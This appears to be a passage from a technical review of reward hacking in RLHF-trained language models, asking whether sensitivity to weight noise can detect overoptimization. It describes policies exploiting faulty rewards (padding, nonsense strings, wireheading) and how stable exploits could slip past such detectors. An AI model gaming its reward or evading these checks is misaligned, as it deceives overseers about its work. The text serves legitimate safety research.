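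This is the closest the study comes to a perturbation test. It measures rewards and KL divergence, not the effect of noise on the weights. The paper calls overoptimized policies "brittle", but it means that they exploit loopholes and may fail after deployment.

### Feedback between the policy and the reward model

Retraining the reward model can also go wrong, because the policy determines what data the reward model is trained on. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a cycle in which the policy moves towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. Retraining corrects some of these errors, but by then the policy has moved to another region where the reward model's scores are inaccurate.

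Let r be the proxy reward of a response and U its true reward. If the reward model takes one training step on that response, with squared error and learning rate η, its score changes by about

−η(r − U)‖∇r‖²

where ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's weights. Suppose r is 8, U is 5, η is 0.1 and ‖∇r‖² is 2. The score then falls by 0.6. A policy that took future retraining into account would discount this response, but ordinary training maximizes the current score. The researchers' method adds a multiple of the expected change to the reward. When the true reward is unknown, they estimate the change from the last two versions of the reward model.

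The gradient norm in the formula concerns the reward model's weights, not the policy's. Gauthier and colleagues make this distinction, and they note that another paper had used the term "alignment collapse" for a different failure, a curvature effect in ordinary fine-tuning.

In the main simulation, a response is a list of ten numbers and the true reward has a single peak. The reward model is a small network with two layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, ordinary training first moved towards the peak but did not reach it. Widening each layer to 256 units largely solved the collapse, and keeping all the earlier data also helped a great deal. The collapse therefore depended on the reward model being too small or having too little of the earlier data to learn from.

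Gauthier and colleagues measured the curvature of the reward model's training loss at 81 points during a run. They were testing their theory's assumption that this loss is strongly convex (curved upwards in every direction), and the assumption failed at every point. These measurements do not show whether the policy was at a sharp maximum.

In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained for 500 rounds, with one prompt per round. A judge model compared the policies' answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions. Ignoring ties, it preferred the corrected policy to the ordinary one 63.2% of the time when the correction used the true reward, and 54.6% when it used the estimate.

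This experiment doesn't show that ordinary training collapsed. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the judge did not compare any of them with the starting model. The "true reward" was also based on the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigned to each response. The version of the correction that used this reward may have done better partly because it kept the policy close to the starting model.

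### Drifting reference models and lost diversity

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, show how a policy can lose diversity even when the preference labels contain no errors. They analyse identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO, with a reference model that mixes the original model and the latest policy. The latest policy's share of this mixture is c.

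The effect is easiest to see with only two responses, which the original model gives equal probability. Suppose people prefer the first with probability q. If L is the policy's log-odds of writing it, then after the next round

new L = cL + b(q − ½)

where b sets how strongly each round follows the preferences. With q = 0.6 and b = 2, each round adds 0.2. If the reference model never changes (c = 0), L stays at 0.2 and the policy writes the preferred response 55% of the time. If c is 0.95, L settles at 4 and the share is 98%. If the latest policy always becomes the reference (c = 1), L keeps growing, and the share reaches 98% after 20 rounds. People prefer the first response only 60% of the time, but the policy almost stops writing the second.

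If L is a weight, as in the earlier example with an exploit and an ordinary response, the average reward is 14 times less sensitive to a small absolute change in L at L = 4 than at L = 0.2. But if the noise is proportional to the weight, the more concentrated policy, at L = 4, is about 1.4 times as sensitive as the other. A loss of entropy could therefore make a policy look flatter or slightly more fragile, depending on the type of noise.

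If preferences are circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the policy may instead keep swinging between responses. Chen and colleagues simulated both cases with preferences among four responses, constructed from human ratings, using 4,924 sets with a consistent ranking and 118 circular ones. Giving the latest policy a larger share of the reference, or following the preferences more strongly, reduced diversity when the ranking was consistent and increased the swings when the preferences were circular. They did not train any language models, so there were no network weights to perturb.

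Roe and colleagues found something similar in real models. When they restarted each DPO cycle from the initial model, traits mostly stopped growing. In the one exception, growth ended after the second cycle. But restarting also reset the reference model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the growth came from a drifting reference or from changes that build up in the weights. Wolf and colleagues' restarts have the same limitation. A moving reference is not always harmful, since the reference resets described earlier usually helped models trained with GRPO.

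Roe and colleagues also tested what they call the brittleness of amplification. In one experiment with ordinary fine-tuning, a trait grew when the first training set had 24 examples and faded when it had 26. This shows sensitivity to the training setup, but not how a finished model would respond to noise in its weights.

### Noisy preferences and merging across rounds

Errors in the preference labels can also accumulate. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with three rounds of DPO. They ranked the responses with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, then reversed a random share of the rankings. They compared ordinary iterative DPO with a method that takes a weighted average of the parameters of policies from successive rounds and uses the merged model as the reference for the next round. The final policy is not merged. The table shows how often GPT-4.1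 Nano preferred each policy's responses to those of the starting model.

| Share of rankings reversed | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, round 1 | 58.2% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| Ordinary, round 2 | 62.0% | 61.5% | 55.4% | 50.1% | 46.7% |
| Ordinary, round 3 | 63.9% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Merged reference, round 3 | 70.8% | 68.4% | 58.9% | 50.1% | 46.4% |

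With clean rankings, performance under ordinary training improved in every round. With 10% of the rankings reversed, it peaked in the second round and then declined, which supports the idea that noisy labels caused the decline. Overoptimization seems an unlikely cause because the score from the reward model that had ranked the responses would have kept rising, but it also fell, from 0.621 to 0.589.

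Merging raised the third-round win rate by 8.7 percentage points when 10% of rankings were reversed and by 6.9 points when none were. Most of its benefit therefore can't come from cancelling the errors the researchers added. Averaging might cancel some of the other randomness in training, such as which responses the policy happens to generate.

Averaging the policies from successive rounds is a poor way to cancel noise, because each policy inherits the errors of the one before. Suppose each round moves the weights 1 unit in a useful direction and adds an independent random error of length 1. After three rounds, the latest policy has 3 units of progress and an error of about 1.7, while the average of the three policies has 2 units of progress and an error of about 1.2. The ratio of error to progress is therefore slightly higher for the average (0.62) than for the latest policy (0.58). Averaging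 the final policies of three independent runs would have cut the error by 42% without losing any progress.

More likely, merging gives the next round a better reference, one that stays closer to the earlier policies. In Chen and colleagues' model, an anchor like this limits how far the policy concentrates. The choice of merging weights also matters. With 10% of rankings reversed, a simple average gave a third-round win rate of 63.7%, while weights that Fu and Xue learned from preference data gave 68.4%. Without a term that kept the learned weights spread out, the weights tended to settle on a single checkpoint, and the win rate was 63.0%. The best results therefore came from combining several policies while favouring the better ones.

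These gains are not evidence that later rounds reach narrower regions. Fu and Xue did not add noise to the policies or report scores for the merged models themselves. If successive rounds had reached separate narrow regions, merging their policies would probably have produced a poor language model and a poor reference. The merged models worked well as references, which suggests that performance stays reasonable at weights between those of successive policies, although the policies could still be fragile in other directions.

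### What each explanation predicts for a noise test

None of these studies measured how a policy responded to random weight changes before it collapsed, so the predictions in the table are inferences from the proposed mechanisms.

| Explanation | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Feedback between policy and reward model | No clear prediction for noise in the policy's weights. Retraining the reward model should lower the scores of the policy's current responses. |
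| Noisy preferences | Larger drops in later rounds if the policy has memorized mislabelled pairs, but not when the labels are clean. |
| Drifting reference model | Similar drops after several short rounds and after one long run with a weaker KL penalty, if both end at the same policy. |
| Loss of entropy | Smaller drops under absolute noise as the policy becomes more predictable, but not necessarily under relative noise. |

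Only the noisy-preference explanation clearly allows the policy to become more sensitive to weight perturbations, and it requires the policy to memorize individual errors. If the policy is instead exploiting a systematic error, such as a reward for apologies, further rounds could strengthen the habit until small perturbations hardly affect it, while response quality keeps falling.

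## False alarms, missed cases and how to test the signal

A fragility test can miss a policy that exploits its reward in a stable way, and it can flag a good policy that is fragile for some other reason. No published study appears to have measured how often either error happens, but worked examples and related experiments give some idea of when to expect each one.

### Exploits that survive noise

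Suppose two policies answer factual questions. The proxy reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and, by mistake, 0.5 points for a stock closing paragraph that adds nothing. The true reward counts only correct answers. We add enough noise to each policy's weights that it loses a tenth of its correct answers.

| | Honest policy | Padding policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 90% | 40% |
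| Answers with padding | 0% | 99.9% |
| Proxy reward | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True reward | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Proxy reward after noise | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The noise barely reduces the padding because the policy is almost certain to pad. A policy that pads 99.9% of its answers has log-odds of about 7 for padding, and if the noise lowers them to 6, it still pads 99.8%. The padding policy therefore loses only 0.04 points, while the honest policy loses 0.09, so a tester who treats the larger loss as a warning sign will reject the better policy.

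The gradient norm would miss the padding too. GRPO compares each response's reward with its group's average. If every response earns the same bonus b, then (rᵢ + b) − (r̄ + b) = rᵢ − r̄, so the bonus has no effect on the gradient. Low reward variance also makes gradients small, as described earlier, and *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves this for PPO as well.

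The padding is an example of the flat but incorrect maxima that Ackermann and colleagues warn about. They say gradient regularization could cause reward hacking if a proxy has such maxima, but they did not see this in their experiments and know of no such proxy. A reward model that overrates long answers seems a plausible example, since a policy can get the extra reward on almost any prompt. In their impact statement, they also warn that the theory covers only certain kinds of reward hacking, and that users who rely too heavily on the method may miss others.

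Some overoptimization doesn't change the policy's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that keeping the outputs with high scores can make a rare error common. Best-of-n sampling does this without changing the policy, so a test of the policy's weights gives the same result however many responses the system picks from.

### Would more capable policies find flatter exploits?

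In the discussion of *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, the post's author asked why a more intelligent agent should find flatter exploits when the mismatch between the proxy and the true objective is the same for every agent. A commenter answered with the aircraft-carrier example and added that an agent able to search more policies is more likely to find a flat exploit, even if 99% of exploits are sharp. If each exploit has an independent 1% chance of being flat, an agent that finds 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one that is flat.

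The author expected the most extreme exploits, such as wireheading, to stay sharp (sensitive to small weight perturbations). In wireheading, an agent takes control of its own reward signal. If this takes five actions in a row, an agent that gets only four right earns much less, because a partial takeover earns little on the intended task. Another commenter suspected that training for robustness without checking the results would produce either a very robust but unintelligent policy or "wireheading with error-correction".

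A language model could correct errors in a similar way by checking its draft for the feature that earns the bonus. If noise makes it leave out the feature in 10% of drafts and the check catches 90% of these omissions, 1% of its final answers lack the feature. Nobody in the discussion tested either view, but someone could repeat the post's experiment with larger models to see whether the hacking agents become less fragile as their size increases.

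### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) offer an indirect test, because they train a model on the average reward of noisy copies of itself. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each update has four steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different Gaussian noise, σεₙ, to the weights of each.
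2. Have each copy answer the prompts, always choosing the most likely next word, and record its reward.
3. Rescale the 30 rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives a score Zₙ for each copy.
4. Move the original weights by α times the average of Zₙεₙ, which is a step towards the noise that earned more reward.

Apart from the rescaling, these steps on average follow the slope of a smoothed objective, which Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, write as the expected reward at w + σε. By the formula for noise given earlier, for small σ this is roughly

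J(w) − ½σ² tr(C)

Evolution strategies (ES) maximize the reward minus the average drop that a noise test would measure. If exploits are usually sharper than legitimate solutions, ES should find fewer exploits.

For example, suppose an exploit earns 2 points at its peak and an honest policy earns 1, and both rewards fall off like bell curves in four weight directions. If the exploit's peak has the same standard deviation as the noise, σ, the noise cuts its average reward from 2 to 0.5. If the honest peak is five times as wide, it keeps 92% of its reward, so the honest policy has the higher average under ES. If we swap the widths, the averages become 1.85 for the exploit and 0.25 for the honest policy, which gives the exploit a larger advantage under ES than under ordinary training.

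Qiu and colleagues compared ES with GRPO by training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to be concise. Each prompt had a shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for "Name one primary color". The reward was minus the difference in length between the model's answer and this one, so any three-character answer to that prompt would have earned the maximum reward. The table shows means and standard deviations over four runs, with rewards rescaled to be positive.

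| Method | KL penalty | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

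Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols when the KL penalty was weak or absent. The researchers saw no hacking with ES, although it had no KL penalty and earned similar rewards. The fragility hypothesis predicts this, but the ES rows cover only eight runs. Even if 31% of ES runs led to hacking, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in eight. The table's averages also leave out the models that hacked, so they don't show whether those models had unusually high KL divergence.

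Qiu and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that a single hacked solution usually has poor solutions around it, which lowers the average that ES maximizes. The other, which doesn't involve flatness, is that GRPO samples words at random, so it can produce a nonsense symbol that earns a high reward and then reinforce it. The ES copies always choose their most likely word. Qiu and colleagues say they still need direct evidence for their account of how ES smooths the reward. They don't report adding noise to the hacked GRPO models and measuring the fall in reward, a test that would have provided some of that evidence.

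Later experiments have mostly used tasks with checkable answers. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found GRPO slightly better than ES in seven of eight comparisons, often by 3 or 4 percentage points. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights reached 56.4% with GRPO and 53.0% with ES. Qiu and colleagues had reported at most 14.8% with GRPO and 37.3% with ES for the same model and task. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the GRPO implementation, the settings or the evaluation may explain the difference. If Qiu and colleagues' version of GRPO was weak on Countdown, it may also have been unusually prone to hacking in the conciseness experiment.

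ES also damaged the model's other abilities in this study. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by about 10% from its best value while the model kept training on Countdown. Ba and colleagues found that, with suitable settings, models largely kept abilities outside the training task, and attributed the earlier forgetting to overfitting on small training sets. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) tested ES on models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights, but it mainly studied how many problems a model can solve in repeated attempts. None of this work tests whether ES keeps a model from exploiting a faulty reward.

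### Does reward hacking have a common geometry?

Sceptics of the ES result point out that with very little noise, ES estimates the same gradient as ordinary reinforcement learning, so it should find the same exploits. More noise changes the objective, but they doubt that this helps in general. They argue that reward hacking is not a natural category for the model or the reward function, so there is no reason to expect all hacks to respond to noise in the same way.

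Suppose a proxy gives higher scores to long answers and a policy learns to write them. This is a skill if users want detail and an exploit if they want brevity. The weights and the proxy are the same in both cases, so every sensitivity probe gives the same result. Because no fragility measurement depends on the true reward, the signal can work only if behaviours people want tend to have broader maxima than behaviours they don't want.

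There may be such a tendency. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* gives a reason to expect it in text, where quality depends on many word choices at once, and Kim and Sim found a correlation in the expected direction in images. But a tendency found in one kind of task may not hold in another, so researchers would have to check it for each kind of reward and exploit.

### A real skill can be fragile

Long chains of reasoning are fragile because a single error can ruin them. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a policy gets each step right 99% of the time. The policy then solves the problem 82% of the time. If noise lowers the reliability of each step to 97%, the success rate falls to 54%. The same noise lowers the success rate of a one-step exploit only from 99% to 97%.

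A model that has learned a real skill can still look fragile, as Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on four tasks with correct answers. On Countdown, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 74.5% with GRPO and to 75.1% with 100 updates of ES. They then moved the original model's weights along the direction each method had taken. Along the GRPO direction, accuracy rose to the trained level within a very short distance and fell quickly beyond it. Along the ES direction, it improved much more gradually. A test that extrapolated by a fixed distance would have flagged the GRPO model, although it had learned to solve the puzzles about as well as the ES model.

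*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) reports a similar pattern in simulated robots. Humanoids that learned to walk through ordinary reinforcement learning were significantly less robust to weight changes than those that learned through evolution strategies (ES).

The controls are policies trained on a trusted reward for the same task, such as an answer check or the gold reward model, until they earn as much proxy reward as the suspect policy. The suspect policy's sensitivity to small weight perturbations is a warning sign only if it exceeds that of the controls. Comparing the policies on problems that need solutions of similar length also helps, because otherwise a policy might look fragile merely because it solves harder problems.

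Hoy and colleagues' measurements also show that random noise can be a weak test of a learned behaviour. Their ES noise had a standard deviation of 0.0015 per weight, which gives a total length of about 95 across 4 billion weights. GRPO's whole weight change on Countdown had a length of 1.00. But random noise barely moves the weights in any one direction, so this noise would typically move the model only about 0.0015 in the direction of GRPO's change, leaving nearly all of that change in place. The noise could still disrupt the behaviour through the other weights, but even long noise vectors don't necessarily undo what training has added.

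### Learning rates and unfinished training

A high learning rate can increase the gradient norm even if the maximum is no sharper. Near a maximum with curvature c in one direction, random errors in the gradient estimate keep the weights moving around the peak. If these errors have standard deviation s and the learning rate η is small, the displacement has a variance of about ηs²/(2c). The gradient is c times the displacement, so its typical size is

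s√(ηc/2)

Quadrupling the learning rate doubles the gradient at the same peak. Lowering the rate is not a simple fix, because Rofin and colleagues found that pretrained models became more sensitive to noise when the rate fell.

The safest control is to give every policy the same learning-rate schedule and number of updates. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of reward hacking, uses 200 training steps and the same optimizer settings for every method. It also uses starting models from late 2024, before reinforcement learning on checkable problems became standard, so that earlier training of this kind could not hide or alter the hacking. A fragility test would need the same precaution and a measurement of the starting model's sensitivity, which long pretraining can increase.

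A tester can rule out unfinished training by waiting until the proxy reward has been level for a fixed number of updates, since the gradient norm in Ackermann and colleagues' summarization run fell only after the reward leveled off. If waiting is impossible, the tester can try each weight change with both signs, as described earlier, to separate slope from curvature. Suppose a change lowers the reward by 0.30 and the opposite change raises it by 0.10. Half the difference between the two drops, 0.20, comes from the slope, and their average, 0.10, comes from the curvature. A tester who tried only the first change and attributed the whole drop to curvature would overestimate the curvature effect threefold.

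### A fair test of the detector

To test how well fragility detects overoptimization, researchers need many training runs with a known true reward. A gold reward model can supply it, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The researchers should define a hacked policy before looking at any fragility scores. For example, they could count a policy as hacked if its gold reward has fallen from its peak by at least a tenth of the peak gain while its proxy reward has kept rising.

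Testing the signal requires more than one run per setting. *SimHack* found that the onset of hacking varies substantially even between repeated runs, and that the initial rate of hacking alone does not determine it. The order of training also matters. By choosing among different orderings of the same scenarios, *SimHack* found some that allowed training to continue 96.6% longer without hacking. Checkpoints from the same run are too similar to count as independent cases. If a detector catches 80% of hacked runs, an estimate of that rate has a standard error of 13 percentage points with 10 hacked runs and 6 points with 50.

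Researchers can then pair each hacked policy with a sound one that has about the same proxy reward and KL divergence. A useless signal would pick the hacked policy in about half of the pairs, and in 27 or more of 40 pairs only about 2% of the time. Policies with similar KL divergence can still differ greatly in how far their weights have moved. After Hoy and colleagues trained models on Countdown, the ES model had a lower KL divergence than the GRPO model (0.21 compared with 0.38), although its weights had moved 87 times as far. Researchers should therefore pair policies trained with the same algorithm, or match weight distance as well.

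Researchers need to choose the alarm threshold, noise level and layers on one set of runs and test them on another. If they try 20 independent versions of a useless signal, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work, the chance that at least one appears to work is 64%.

The noise also has to be the right size. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026), compressing each weight to 4 bits reduced success on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, to single-digit percentages for every policy, so differences between policies were no longer informative. One solution is to choose the noise level that lowers the starting model's score on an unrelated benchmark by a fixed share, such as 5%, and use that level for all policies.

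The runs should include several kinds of exploit, such as a bonus for one word, a bonus for padding and a judge that formatting can fool. Results should be reported separately for each kind, because a good average could hide a complete failure to detect padding. The testbed in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) could help, since it provides reference points for when hacking begins in each run. The paper also describes a detector that compares early and late checkpoints, because a single response may look fluent even when a comparison reveals a shortcut. Researchers could run a fragility test on the same checkpoints and score it the same way.

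### Signals that compete with fragility

Fragility is useful only if it adds information to the signals developers already have. Of these, KL divergence takes the least compute to measure, but it can differ greatly between sound policies. In the conciseness experiment, GRPO with a penalty of 0.0167 and ES with the larger noise earned almost the same reward without visible hacking, yet GRPO's KL divergence was about twice as high.

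A second option is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. If five models give a garbled response scores of 4, 1, −2, 3 and −1, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2.3, which suggests that the response is unlike their training data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested two ways to combine such scores, taking the lowest or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. With best-of-n sampling, both methods practically eliminated overoptimization, even when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, both always reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

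Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the members sometimes make the same mistakes. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining runs generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In the padding example, five reward models that all add 0.5 for the closing paragraph would agree on the bonus. Disagreement and fragility may therefore miss the same exploits.

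A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, treat the model's added LoRA weights as uncertain and approximate their probable values with a Gaussian distribution. The variance of a response's score is then

Λ = ∇rᵀ Σ ∇r

where ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to those weights and Σ is the covariance of the weights. Σ is large in directions that the preference data did not pin down. Suppose the data fix one direction with a variance of 0.01 and leave another with a variance of 1. If a response's score has a gradient of length 2 in the first direction, its standard deviation is 0.2, and in the second direction it is 2. Subtracting one standard deviation reduces a score of 5 in the first case to 4.8, and a score of 6 in the second case to 4, which reverses their order.

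In this method, by contrast, flatness is a warning sign. If the reward model's training loss is flat in some direction, the data barely constrain the weights in that direction, so scores that depend on it deserve less trust. Yang and colleagues give an example of a response that such a method should catch. It kept repeating words like "integrity", "quality" and "compliance", and the proxy scored it at 7.1 while the gold reward model scored it at −0.9. In their experiments, the uncertainty penalty grew as the KL divergence increased and gave considerably better gold scores, but they tested it with best-of-n sampling, not reinforcement learning.

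Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also perturb the reward model instead of the policy. For each response, they find the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would move the response from above its group's average to below it, or the reverse. This distance is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where A is the response's reward minus the group average, h is the reward model's internal representation of the response and h̄ is the group's average representation. A response with A = 0.5 and a distance of 10 from h̄ has Δ = 0.05, so a tiny change would reverse the decision. Their method gives such responses less influence on training, and achieved the highest win rates in most of their tests.

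A consistent bias can still pass this check. If a padded response differs from the group only in a padding feature of size t, and the last layer gives that feature a weight of 0.3, then A = 0.3t and ‖h − h̄‖ = t. This makes Δ = 0.3, six times the value in the previous example. The method therefore classifies the extra reward for padding as reliable.

Fresh labels avoid this problem, provided the labellers don't share the proxy's bias. Developers can show people responses from the current policy and from an earlier checkpoint and ask which they prefer. If people prefer the current policy only 40% of the time, 200 comparisons give a standard error of 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect the decline. Ackermann and colleagues note that updating the proxy with new data from the current policy is one solution to reward hacking, but can be costly. The most realistic use for a fragility test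 may be to choose which checkpoints' responses to label.

### How often an alarm would be right

Even a fairly accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when reward hacking is rare. If 50 of 1,000 checkpoints show reward hacking, and the test flags 80% of those and 20% of the sound ones, it flags 40 hacking checkpoints and 190 sound ones. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

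| | Hacked | Sound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms, or 17%, are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 4%. In an experiment where half the policies are hacked, 80% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Researchers should therefore report the detection and false-alarm rates separately, so that developers can apply them to their own base rate.

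If developers acted only when a second signal with the same error rates agreed with the first, the share of correct alarms would rise to 46%, assuming the two signals make independent errors. The improvement would be smaller if both tend to rise whenever a policy is learning quickly.

The detector could still reduce labelling. Checking all 1,000 checkpoints with 200 comparisons each would take 200,000 comparisons, while checking the 230 flagged ones would take 46,000 and find up to 40 of the 50 hacked policies. A random sample of 230 would contain about 12. This advantage depends on most exploits being fragile. If most resembled padding and the test flagged only 30% of hacked policies, 15 of 205 alarms would be correct, or about 7%, which is little better than the 5% expected from choosing checkpoints at random.
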